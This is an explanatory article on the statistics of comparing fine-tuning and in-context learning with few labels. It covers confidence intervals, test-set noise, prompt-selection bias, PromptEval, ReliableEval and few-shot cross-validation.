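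$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

One failure in ten runs gives A an interval from 2% to 40%, and no failures in ten gives B one from 0% to 28%. The more familiar formula, $\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, would give B an interval from 0% to 0%, even though ten runs without a failure don't prove that B never fails.

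Telling two failure rates apart takes many more runs than seeing a single failure. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) calculated how many were needed in a reinforcement learning comparison that trained two networks, one with memory and one without, on each seed. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in the share of seeds that learn the task requires 93 seeds. A 5-point difference requires 369, since halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of seeds needed. The numbers would be different for language models, but the quadrupling also applies to them.

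### How uncertain a standard deviation is

A standard deviation from a few runs is a rough estimate. SAS's *The UNIVARIATE Procedure*, part of the manual for a statistics program, gives the usual 95% interval for normal scores:

$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \quad\text{to}\quad s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}.$$

Here $\chi^2_{0.025}$ and $\chi^2_{0.975}$ are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a chi-square distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of a sum of $n-1$ squared standard normal draws.

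| Runs | Lower end, as a multiple of $s$ | Upper end, as a multiple of $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.28 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.83 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 1.16 |

B's standard deviation of 1.6 points is therefore compatible with a true value between 1.1 and 3.0.

This matters when a paper claims that one method is steadier than another. With five runs of each method, the larger standard deviation must be at least 3.1 times the smaller for an F-test, the standard comparison of two variances, to find a significant difference at the 5% level. With ten runs of each, it must be at least 2.0 times the smaller. In Gao and colleagues' film-review results, fine-tuning's standard deviation was 2.9 times that of in-context learning. This is below the five-run threshold, so even a nearly threefold difference over five runs is weak evidence that one method is steadier.

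Uncertainty about the standard deviation also affects plans for later experiments. From three seeds, Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per set-up, and that an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. But the number of seeds needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, and the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7. The larger effect could therefore need anywhere from three seeds to more than 400 per set-up.

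The chi-square interval is very unreliable for a method like A. If A's true failure rate is one run in ten, its true standard deviation is about 10 points. In 35% of ten-run experiments no run fails, so the estimated standard deviation is near 1.6 and the interval is about 1.1 to 2.9. The 95% interval therefore misses the true standard deviation in at least a third of experiments. With five runs, the share of experiments in which no run fails rises to 59%.

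### Noise from a small test set

Part of the variation between measured scores comes from the test set, which is only a sample of the reviews that the model might meet. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing a standard error with every score. For a run with accuracy $a$ on $m$ independent questions, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{m}}.$$

At 80% accuracy on 200 questions, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval is 74.5% to 85.5%. Halving the standard error would take 800 questions.

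Run 9's score of 52% is far outside this noise. A classifier with a true accuracy of 85% has a standard error of 2.5 points on 200 reviews, so 52% is 13 standard errors too low. B's lowest score is only about one standard error below its mean, so it may reflect the test reviews as much as that run's training reviews.

Miller's interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues tested how well this works with few questions by simulating 80,000 test results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, for models whose true accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers to see how much the average changes, also gave intervals that were too narrow.

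Their two recommended replacements are the Wilson interval and a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. After $S$ correct answers out of $m$, the plausible accuracies follow a $\mathrm{Beta}(1+S,\ 1+m-S)$ distribution, and the interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. The choice of interval makes little difference for the developer's test set. For 160 correct out of 200, Wilson gives 73.9% to 85.0%, within a point of the simpler formula. The choice matters for a set of 20 validation examples. If the model gets all 20 right, the simple formula gives a zero-width interval at 100%, while Wilson gives 84% to 100%.

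A more serious error arises when the questions are related. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on sets of 100 school problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, but 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. An interval that treated the 100 problems as independent contained the target score only 51% of the time.

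With $V$ questions from each source, the standard error grows by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{1+(V-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a source are, from 0 to 1. If the 200 test reviews covered 20 films with ten reviews each, and $\rho$ were 0.1, the standard error would rise from 2.8 points to 3.9. In Qiu's experiment, $\rho$ was about 0.74 and the formula gave a factor of 2.8, while the measured factor was 3.5. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but the 100-template sets used up much of the pool, which made their scores unusually steady.

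### What a shared test set changes

The developer scores every run on the same 200 reviews. If these happen to be easy, all the scores go up together, and the variation between runs doesn't reveal it. To separate the sources of variation, write the result of run $c$ on question $j$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong) as

$$z_j(c) = \mu + a_c + b_j + e_{cj},$$

where $a_c$ is how much better than average the run is, $b_j$ is how easy the question is, and $e_{cj}$ is whatever remains. Let their variances be $\sigma_a^2$, $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. For independent questions and runs, the variance of

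- single runs on the same questions is $\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2/m$
- single runs with new questions each time is $\sigma_a^2 + (\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2)/m$
- the mean of $n$ runs on the same questions is $\sigma_a^2/n + \sigma_b^2/m + \sigma_e^2/(nm)$, if the mean is meant to describe reviews in general.

When runs share a test set, the variation between them does not include the term $\sigma_b^2/m$, and adding runs does not remove it from the error of the mean.

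At 80% accuracy, the 200 reviews contribute about 8 squared points of variance (2.8 squared). Suppose three quarters of this comes from how easy the reviews are. Then all runs share 6 squared points, and the other 2 vary from run to run. B's scores have a variance of 2.7 squared points, so test-set noise would account for about 2 of these, and B's true accuracy would have a standard deviation of only about 0.8 points across runs.

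B's mean, however, becomes much less certain. The earlier interval of 79.0% to 81.0% describes B's average accuracy on these 200 reviews. For reviews in general, the standard error is $\sqrt{2.7/10 + 6} \approx 2.5$ points, which widens the interval to about 75% to 85%.

A shared test set is still the right choice for comparing methods, because an easy set helps both. Miller therefore recommends analysing the difference between two models on each question. If their standard errors are $\mathrm{SE}_A$ and $\mathrm{SE}_B$ and their results have correlation $r$, the standard error of the difference is

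$$\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}.$$

If two classifiers each have a standard error of 2.8 points, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of 4.0 points on separate test sets, or 2.8 points on a shared one if $r$ is 0.5. A two-point lead in a single pair of runs is smaller than either standard error of the difference.

In an example with a correlation of 0.5 between models, Miller calculates that a benchmark needs about 969 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Under the same assumptions, 200 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a 6.6-point difference.

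### How much can repeated running reduce the error?

If a model samples its answers, asking each question several times removes some of the noise from its score. Miller calculates the reduction for a test whose questions are spread evenly from those the model always gets wrong to those it always gets right. Two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions.

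Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, a revised version of a June paper, measured the gain on real results. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with five runs under each of two prompts, and used an online judge to check each program. Let $p_i$ be the chance that a model solves problem $i$. With $N$ problems and $R$ runs, the variance of the score is

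$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_p^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right),$$

where $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance of the $p_i$ and $\mu_w$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$. Even unlimited runs only remove $\mu_w/R$, so they divide the variance of a single run by at most $1+\mu_w/\sigma_p^2$.

For the median model, this limit was 1.34, which makes a confidence interval 14% narrower. For Gemini 3 Flash, the model with the most to gain, it was 1.71, or 23% narrower. In Miller's example the limit is 3, or 42% narrower. The limits were lower for the programming problems because, on average, a model solved about 80% of them either in all five runs or in none, and repeating such a problem adds almost no information.

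Treating all 495 answers as independent gives the wrong interval, both for accuracy on these 99 problems and for accuracy on new problems of the same kind. GPT-4.1 solved 59.6% of the problems, and that method gave an interval 8.6 points wide. Zhou, Wen and colleagues' interval was 18.2 points wide for new problems and 4.1 points wide for these 99 alone. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking were too close to separate. The researchers still recommend a pilot of two or three runs, because a single run can't show how much of the variance comes from sampling.

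The 14% figure applies to one benchmark and mostly to a temperature of 0.3. More importantly, each run repeated the same prompt. Changing the examples in a few-shot prompt can raise or lower accuracy on all questions together. This shared shift is the $a_c$ in the earlier formula, and it averages out over runs with different examples. The table continues the example in which the test reviews contribute 6 squared points of variance, which more runs cannot remove.

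| Runs | Standard error of A's mean | Standard error of B's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

Ten runs narrow the interval by about 15% for B, much as in the programming study, and by more than 60% for A.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove sampling noise, unless the model will run that way in use. In a true-or-false version of the evenly spread example, one sampled answer per question has a total variance of $1/4$, with $1/12$ from the questions and $1/6$ from sampling. At temperature zero, the answer to each question is fixed as right or wrong, and the variance between questions alone is $1/4$. The total is the same, but repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

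### PromptEval: estimating many prompts from partial results

The 5th percentile over 100 prompt templates normally requires testing all 100 on the whole test set. With 200 reviews, that takes 20,000 answers. Maia Polo and colleagues developed PromptEval to estimate such quantiles from a small part of the grid:

1. List the templates as rows and the questions as columns.
2. Choose which cells to fill. The algorithm takes one of the templates with the fewest answers so far, pairs it with the least-used question that it hasn't yet met, and repeats until the budget runs out.
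3. Fit a model to the results. The probability that template $i$ gives a correct answer to question $j$ is $$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}},$$ where $\theta_i$ measures how well the template works and $\beta_j$ how hard the question is. Some versions calculate $\theta_i$ from features of the template's text, such as its punctuation, so that results from one template inform the estimates for similar ones.
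4. Estimate each template's accuracy by using the real answers where they exist and the predicted probabilities everywhere else.
5. Sort the 100 estimates and read off the quantile.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks for which they had the full grids: MMLU (exam questions), BIG-bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and LMentry (simple language tasks). The data covered 11 to 16 open models and 100 to 259 templates per task, depending on the benchmark. They hid most of each grid, keeping 200 to 1,600 answers, and compared the estimated distribution with the true one. Overall, every version of PromptEval gave a much more accurate estimate than averaging the visible answers for each template. When they kept only a fifth of the templates, PromptEval was still more accurate, but by a smaller margin.

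They also used it to estimate how a language model's scores change when the judge that grades them gets 100 different prompts. With about 2% of the grid, the version that represents each template's text numerically had an average error across all quantiles of 1.2 to 1.4 points for the four models tested, compared with 6.5 to 7.7 points for simple averaging.

Maia Polo and colleagues report that 200 answers are enough to estimate the median accuracy across templates, but that extreme quantiles are usually hard to estimate and need more answers. With 200 answers and 100 templates, each template has two answers. A template with a true accuracy of 80% gets both wrong 4% of the time, so if all 100 templates were this accurate, about four would score 0%. The fitted model corrects for this by pulling such results towards the rest, but that can also make a template that does fail look better than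 it is. With 1,600 answers, each template has 16, and the standard error at 80% accuracy is still 10 percentage points before the model's correction.

The lowest quantile they test individually is the 5th percentile, which is the fifth-lowest score among 100 templates. The four templates below it could fail completely without changing it. If the model in step 3 is correct, the estimates provably approach the true quantiles as the numbers of templates and questions grow, but the proof gives no guarantee for a particular budget.

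### ReliableEval: resampling until the moments are stable

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, ask how many prompts a study needs before its mean and variance settle down. (Statisticians call quantities of this kind moments.) The recipe has four steps:

1. Set a tolerance $\epsilon$ and an accepted risk $\delta$ of exceeding it. Lior and colleagues suggest 0.01, or one point of accuracy, and 0.1.
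2. Define the changes that leave a prompt's meaning intact, such as rewording the instruction or reordering the answer options.
3. Test one reference model on a large number of random prompts, such as 100, and treat the results as the truth. Then take smaller subsets and find the smallest size $n^*$ at which the 95th percentile of the deviations is no more than $\epsilon$.
4. Test all the models on $n^*$ random prompts and publish the distribution of their scores.

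They tried it on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and three benchmarks, using Llama-3.3-70B as the reference model. The number of prompts needed depended on both the model and the benchmark. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many prompts as Llama-3.3-70B, so a cheap model can sometimes give a safe estimate of $n^*$. This could save a lot of money, since the reference runs cost $420, while each of the other four models cost $60 to $100.

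The recipe can underestimate the number of runs needed for a method that varies widely. As a subset grows toward all 100 reference runs, its mean must approach theirs, even if 100 runs are too few to estimate the true mean well. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points, keeping the sample mean within one point of the true mean 95% of the time takes about $(1.96\sigma)^2$ runs, or about 430 for A's standard deviation of 10.6. Comparing subsets with only 100 reference runs would give an $n^*$ of about 82.

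The tolerance of 0.01 for the variance is also too loose to be useful. On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 10 points is a variance of $0.1^2 = 0.01$, so a variance estimate of zero would be within the tolerance for any method with a standard deviation below 10 points.

Lior and colleagues don't test the minimum or any low quantile, and the mean can stabilize before any rare failure appears. The method in the earlier example scores 85.3% but falls to 52% in 1% of runs. Its standard deviation is 3.3 points, so about 42 runs bring the estimated mean within a point of its true value, but there is a 66% chance that none of those runs fails.

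Both methods save computation on prompting. Fine-tuning usually requires training the model again for each new configuration, and PromptEval reduces only the number of test answers, which often take less computation than training.

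## How does choosing the best prompt or checkpoint distort the comparison?

A researcher who tries several prompts and reports the highest score makes the method look better than it is, because that score is partly due to luck. Each extra prompt is another chance of a lucky score, so a comparison tends to favour whichever method was tried with more prompts.

### Twenty equally good prompts

Suppose the developer writes 20 prompts for the film reviews and scores each on 100 validation examples. Every prompt has a true accuracy of 80%, so it makes no difference which one the developer picks. Each measured score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/100}$, or 4 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of 20 scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the best prompt should read about

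$$80 + 1.87 \times 4 \approx 87.5\%.$$

On new reviews it will score 80%, like the other 19. More prompts increase the excess and more validation examples reduce it.

| Prompts tried | 100 validation examples | 400 validation examples | 1,600 validation examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 5 | 84.7 | 82.3 | 81.2 |
| 20 | 87.5 | 83.7 | 81.9 |
| 100 | 90.0 | 85.0 | 82.5 |

The errors are rarely independent in practice, because all the prompts are scored on the same validation examples. An easy set raises all 20 scores together, which doesn't affect which prompt wins. If every pair of scores has correlation $r$, the expected excess shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-r}$, so with $r = 0.5$ the best prompt scores 85.3% on average. Scores for checkpoints from a single fine-tuning run are probably more strongly correlated, since each checkpoint is trained from the one before, so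 choosing among 20 checkpoints should distort the score less than choosing among 20 unrelated prompts.

Real prompts also differ in quality, so the best score contains some real improvement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the part that is luck. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the measured scores, $h^2$ the share of their variance that comes from true differences, and $\kappa$ the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws. The best candidate then overstates its true accuracy by

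$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa.$$

If the true accuracies of the 20 prompts have a standard deviation of 3 points around 80% and the noise has a standard deviation of 4 points, then $\sigma$ is 5 and $h^2$ is $9/25$. The best prompt scores 89.3%, but its true accuracy is about 83.4%. It is still better than the average prompt, but nearly two thirds of its apparent advantage is due to noise.

Keeping a new prompt only if it scores higher than the old one can mislead a developer, even when only one new prompt is tested. Suppose the new prompt is truly 4 points worse and the measured difference has a standard error of 4 points. The new prompt will score higher 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured difference will be about 6 points too high on average.

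### What this does to a comparison

If two methods both have a true accuracy of 80%, but one is scored on the best of 20 prompts and the other on a single prompt, the first will appear to lead by 7.5 points on average. If the second is scored on the best of five prompts instead, the first will still appear to lead by almost three points.

Comparing the best result of one method with the average result of another is worse still. In the ten-run table, A leads B by two points on the mean. A's best run leads B's mean by eight points, while B's best run ties with A's mean at 82%. A paper could report a large lead or none from the same 20 runs. Researchers who want to report the best prompt's accuracy need to measure it on data that wasn't used to choose the prompt, and give both methods the same number of tries.

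Selection also makes a method look steadier. If each published run is the highest of 20 candidates with the same expected accuracy, the standard deviation between runs falls from 4 points to about 2.1. Selection hides failures too. If a researcher always ran a method twice and published the better result, a method that fails one time in ten would show a failure only one time in 100.

### How large is the bias in real experiments?

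In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark. An automatic search left six or ten candidate prompts per model, and the researchers scored each one on more than 1,000 further questions. The best prompt scored 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method.

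Some of that excess is a real gain. The reference value describes a rule that picks among the candidates with nearly equal probability, so it includes little of the benefit of finding a good prompt. Zhang and colleagues also chose the winner on one part of the questions and scored it on the rest, over many splits. The winner's original score was only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than that estimate, and this gap is a better measure of the luck involved.

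The gap between validation and test results can be wider with few validation examples. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 revise prompts for two smaller models over at most three rounds, and kept the version that did best on 14 to 32 validation examples. In the 17 runs that returned a revised prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation examples and 5.2 on unseen test questions. Twelve of these runs improved on validation, but three of those twelve got worse on the test. On a task about the legal definition of hearsay, GPT-4o-mini gained 12 points on validation and lost two on the test. GPT-5 also saw the validation examples while revising, so it may have fitted the prompts to them, which would widen the gap.

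A small validation set can also hide a real difference between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right but differed by more than eight points on 120 new ones.

The same bias affects public rankings of models. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated it in *SOTA or Luck?* by redrawing each benchmark's tasks at random, ranking the models again, and measuring how far the new winner's score exceeded its original one. Across 14 benchmarks, the top score was 0.09 to 3.86 points too high by their estimate. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks with 173 ranked models, the estimate was 0.9 points. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

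### Labels that a few-shot user would not have

The complaint about tuning in few-shot research goes back to Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021). *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* pointed out that papers claimed to learn from a handful of examples but chose prompts and settings on large validation sets. Brown and colleagues, for instance, had used validation accuracy to compare phrasings and numbers of demonstrations for GPT-3. A user with only sixteen labelled reviews can't do this, and if they had a thousand more, they could train on them instead. Perez and colleagues called the usual practice "tuned few-shot learning" and argued that the fair comparison is with ordinary training on the same total number of labels. In "true few-shot learning", the researcher makes every choice using only the few given examples.

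They tested two rules for doing so. Cross-validation divides the labelled examples into $K$ equal parts, called folds. The model learns from all the folds but one, the researcher measures its loss on the remaining fold, and the process repeats for every fold. Minimum description length (MDL) takes the folds in order and measures the loss on each one after the model has learned only from those before it. If $L(F_k \mid \cdot)$ is the loss on fold $k$ after learning from the folds behind the bar, the two scores are

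$$\mathrm{CV} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(F_k \mid \text{all other folds}), \qquad \mathrm{MDL} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(F_k \mid F_1,\dots,F_{k-1}).$$

With sixteen reviews and one review per fold, cross-validation predicts each review's label from the other fifteen reviews. MDL predicts the first label without any other reviews, the second from the first review, and so on. Both methods select the prompt with the lowest loss. To choose prompts, Perez and colleagues used the negative log-probability of the correct answer as the loss, because accuracy on five examples would produce many ties.

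"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" tested prompt selection with nine models, from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, on 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. Each kind had five labelled examples for choosing among about 12 candidate prompts. The chosen prompts were slightly more accurate than the average prompt but 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best one. For the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick.

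The choices were also unreliable. In about 27% of cases, the chosen prompt was around 13% less accurate than the average prompt. With the largest model, it was sometimes 40% worse. Raising the number of examples to 40 did not consistently help in the smaller models tested this way. Penalising prompts whose cross-validation loss varied a lot did not help either.

The 5 to 7 points somewhat overstate how much accuracy is lost by having few labels. Perez and colleagues chose the best prompts using the same test scores they reported, with 120 questions of each kind, so those scores partly reflect the luck described above. The comparison with the average prompt does not have this problem.

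### The drop for ADAPET

Perez and colleagues also tested settings for fine-tuning, using ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on the SuperGLUE language benchmark. ADAPET's designers had chosen its settings on validation data. Perez and colleagues used only 32 labelled examples to choose among 16 combinations of four checkpoints and four values of another training setting. They repeated this with four sets of 32. The table also shows RTE, one of the eight tasks.

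| How the settings were chosen | Average over eight tasks | RTE mean | RTE standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on held-out data | 77.2 | 76.7 | 1.8 |
| Average of all 16 combinations | 73.9 | 70.8 | 2.5 |
| MDL | 73.4 | 70.4 | 8.5 |
| Cross-validation | 73.0 | 68.7 | 7.0 |
| Worst on held-out data | 69.4 | 63.2 | 4.0 |

Choosing without held-out data lowered scores by 2 to 10 points, depending on the task. On average, both rules did slightly worse than random choice. ADAPET's average also fell below the 74.1 of PET, an older method that it had appeared to beat by three points. That comparison may be uneven, since Perez and colleagues doubted that methods like PET had been designed without any validation data.

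The standard deviations on RTE suggest that selection can add run-to-run variance. A new set of 32 examples changes both what the model learns and which settings the developer picks. However, four sets give only rough estimates of the standard deviations, and the other figures vary less than those of a single fixed choice would, because they either average over 16 combinations or always take the best.

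In image recognition, *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) also found that cross-validation does not reliably pick good settings from a few examples. It notes that earlier comparisons often tuned on large validation sets.

### The best of many random guessers

If a researcher reports the accuracy of the best of many prompts, a single random guesser is too lenient a baseline. Yauney and Mimno propose comparing that accuracy with the best accuracy among an equal number of random guessers.

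Suppose $t$ guessers each answer $n$ questions and get each one right with probability $p$. Let $F(k)$ be the binomial probability that one guesser gets at most $k$ right. The best guesser gets at most $k$ right only if all of them do, which has probability $F(k)^t$. The probability that the best guesser gets exactly $k$ right is therefore $F(k)^t - F(k-1)^t$, and its expected accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n} k\left[F(k)^t - F(k-1)^t\right].$$

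On 100 two-choice questions, the expected accuracy of the best guesser is 50% with one guesser, 57.5% with ten and about 64% with 200. On 1,000 questions, reaching 57.5% would take more than 10,000 guessers. For the 20 prompts in the earlier example, the same formula with $p = 0.8$ gives exactly what the normal approximation slightly overestimated, an expected best accuracy of 87.2%.

Yauney and Mimno applied this baseline to six compressed language models with about 7 billion weights on 16 tasks, trying up to 200 sets of demonstrations each time. Of the 288 best scores, 255 beat the usual chance level, but 56 of those 255 (22%) did not beat the best of the random guessers. Four of the 16 tasks accounted for 44 of these 56.

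That share is high because the models were weak and the tasks had at most 200 questions. The share was smaller when Yauney and Mimno reanalysed published results.

| Results | Prompts tried | Beat one guesser | Beat the best guesser | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mizrahi and colleagues, BIG-bench Hard | 10 | 152 | 147 | 3.3% |
| Mizrahi and colleagues, BIG-bench Lite | 10 | 116 | 109 | 6.0% |
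| Sclar and colleagues | 320 | 51 | 46 | 9.8% |

The baseline treats the guessers as independent, but one model's answers under different prompts usually overlap, so the baseline can be too strict. Still, a score just above it doesn't prove skill, because the best of $t$ guessers beats its own expected score about half the time.

Yauney and Mimno also checked how well each baseline predicts whether a prompt will beat chance on held-out questions. When the best validation score beat the stronger baseline, the prompt with that score was more likely to beat chance on those questions. But using the stronger baseline also meant rejecting more prompts that would have beaten chance, so its predictions were right 79% of the time, against 82% for the usual baseline.

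A reader can calculate this baseline only if the paper states how many prompts the researchers tried. Of 20 randomly sampled conference papers from 2023 on in-context learning, three stated that they reported the highest score over several prompts, and only one of those gave how many times it used the validation set.

### Cross-validation with a handful of labels

The simplest way to get an undistorted score is to choose the prompt or checkpoint on one set of labelled examples and report its score on another. With only sixteen reviews, though, splitting them leaves fewer to learn from. Cross-validation avoids this problem by using each review for both purposes in turn.

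In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk (2023) tested how well such estimates work for image recognition. They used five learning methods and three collections of photographs, with five labelled photographs for each of five classes. They estimated each model's accuracy from those 25 photographs alone, then compared the estimate with the model's accuracy on a much larger test set.

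| Way of estimating accuracy | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | 4.7 to 14.0 |
| One held-out part | 7.3 to 27.4 |
| Leaving out one photograph at a time | 9.8 to 52.7 |
| Bootstrap (random resampling) | 10.6 to 43.5 |

Five-fold cross-validation was usually the most accurate, but still poor. On miniImageNet, every combination of method and estimate was wrong by more than 10 points at least half the time.

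Leaving out one example at a time normally gives a good estimate of accuracy, but here it sometimes failed. For one method on miniImageNet, the estimate was 17% when the true accuracy was 60%. Shimabucoro and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance. Holding out one photograph leaves its class with four training examples while every other class has five, so the test photograph always belongs to the rarest class.

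The developer could run into the same problem. Holding out one positive review from a balanced set of sixteen leaves seven positive and eight negative. If each review is held out in turn, a model that always predicts the more common label among the rest will be wrong on all sixteen, although its true accuracy is 50%. Real models can also favor the more common label, as Zhao and colleagues found with GPT-3. Holding out one positive and one negative review together keeps the remaining reviews balanced.

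The estimates also ranked the candidates poorly, with a correlation of at most about 0.4 with the true order. This matters because a developer may not need accurate estimates if the ranking is correct. Leaving out one photograph at a time and bootstrapping were both better at ranking candidates than at estimating accuracy, probably because their errors push all the estimates in the same direction.

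Choosing a learning method separately for each task brought mixed results. On the CIFAR-FS photographs, the best selection rule reached 73.4% accuracy, compared with 72.1% for always using the best single method. On miniImageNet, it reached 64.3%, compared with 66.1% for always using ProtoNet, so using a sensible default chosen beforehand can be better than choosing with too few labels.

*The Sample Complexity of Parameter-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) reports that, with 32 or fewer validation shots, picking the settings with the lowest validation loss gave a worse model than leaving the image model CLIP untuned. A more cautious rule, which takes into account how far the weights have moved from the original model, improved on untuned CLIP.

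### Predict first, then train

Cross-validation is also expensive for fine-tuning, because every fold needs its own training run. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, propose a procedure that needs only one run for each combination of settings:

1. Put the labelled examples in a random order.
2. Take the next example and have the model predict its answer. If the method uses demonstrations, draw them from the examples that came earlier.
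3. Record whether the prediction was right.
4. Train the model on that example for a set number of steps, again with earlier examples as demonstrations if the method uses them.
5. Repeat until no examples remain, then average the recorded results.

Each example tests the model before the model learns from it, so no label is used only for validation. The researcher repeats this for every combination of settings and keeps the model with the highest average score. The method is similar to the MDL rule, except that the same model keeps learning instead of starting again for each fold.

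The average is useful for choosing, but it does not estimate the final model's accuracy, because it includes predictions made when the model had seen almost no data. For the largest fine-tuned model, the average was 68.4%, while the finished model scored 72.6% on test questions. The winning average also benefits from luck because it is selected for being the highest. Bornschein and colleagues therefore report accuracy on 100 separate test examples per task.

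One study compared three methods on the 23 tasks of BIG-bench Hard, using three sizes of Google's Gemma 2: in-context learning, fine-tuning, and a combination that fine-tunes the model on prompts containing demonstrations and supplies demonstrations again at test time. For both kinds of fine-tuning, the step size and number of passes over the training data were selected from 15 combinations.

| Labelled examples | Method | 2 billion weights | 9 billion | 27 billion |
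|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Fine-tuning | 27.3 | 52.8 | 62.6 |
| 30 | In-context learning | 37.2 | 57.1 | 64.6 |
| 30 | Combination | 55.3 | 68.7 | 72.3 |
| About 150 | Fine-tuning | 50.7 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| About 150 | In-context learning | 37.6 | 56.6 | 64.2 |
| About 150 | Combination | 67.5 | 78.7 | 81.8 |

Combining fine-tuning with in-context learning worked best throughout. With 30 examples, fine-tuning alone did worse than in-context learning, but it overtook in-context learning at about 150 examples. In-context learning did not improve with the extra labels.

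The selection was not equally strict for every method. For in-context learning, Bornschein and colleagues tried prompts with 1 to 100 demonstrations and reported the result for whichever number worked best, apparently judged by test accuracy. This favours in-context learning, so the combination's lead over it is, if anything, understated. But this selection could explain in-context learning's two-point lead over fine-tuning at 27 billion weights with 30 examples.

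Unreadable answers may also have lowered the smallest model's fine-tuning scores. On a task with two options, the 2-billion-parameter model averaged 1.4% during fine-tuning, far below chance, and 85.2% with the combination. The demonstrations probably showed it how to format its answer.

To check whether choosing settings separately for each task was worthwhile, they compared it with using one configuration for all 23 tasks. They picked that configuration by test accuracy, which gave it an unfair advantage. Choosing per task still raised fine-tuning's accuracy by 1.7 to 2.9 points with 30 examples and by 4.4 to 9.5 points with about 150. For the combination of methods, it made almost no difference with 30 examples and added 1.0 to 2.7 points with about 150. Choosing per task therefore finds useful settings when labels are fairly plentiful, but the gains with 30 examples are close to the margin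 of error.

That margin is two standard errors of the mean over five seeds, or about 2 points for the averages over tasks. Single runs vary more, since a standard error of 1 point over five seeds implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, even after averaging over 23 tasks. If the seeds affect each task independently, the typical standard deviation on one task is $\sqrt{23}$ times as large, or roughly 11 points. A developer who fine-tunes a model once for one task could therefore get an accuracy well below the one in the table.

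## What should a small-data comparison run and report?

Many papers don't report enough for a reader to notice a run like method A's ninth. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) read 85 language-processing papers from 2015 to 2021 that mentioned both random seeds and neural networks, and judged the use of seeds risky in 48 of them. Half of the 48 relied on a single fixed seed. The other half compared methods over several runs that differed only in the seed, which covers a small and biased subset of the models a method can produce. Bethard calls the estimate conservative because papers that never mention a seed probably used a fixed one too.

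One of Bethard's remedies is to choose the seed on validation data, like any other setting. This makes sense for comparing the best models that two methods can produce if labels are plentiful, but less sense if the validation set has only sixteen reviews.

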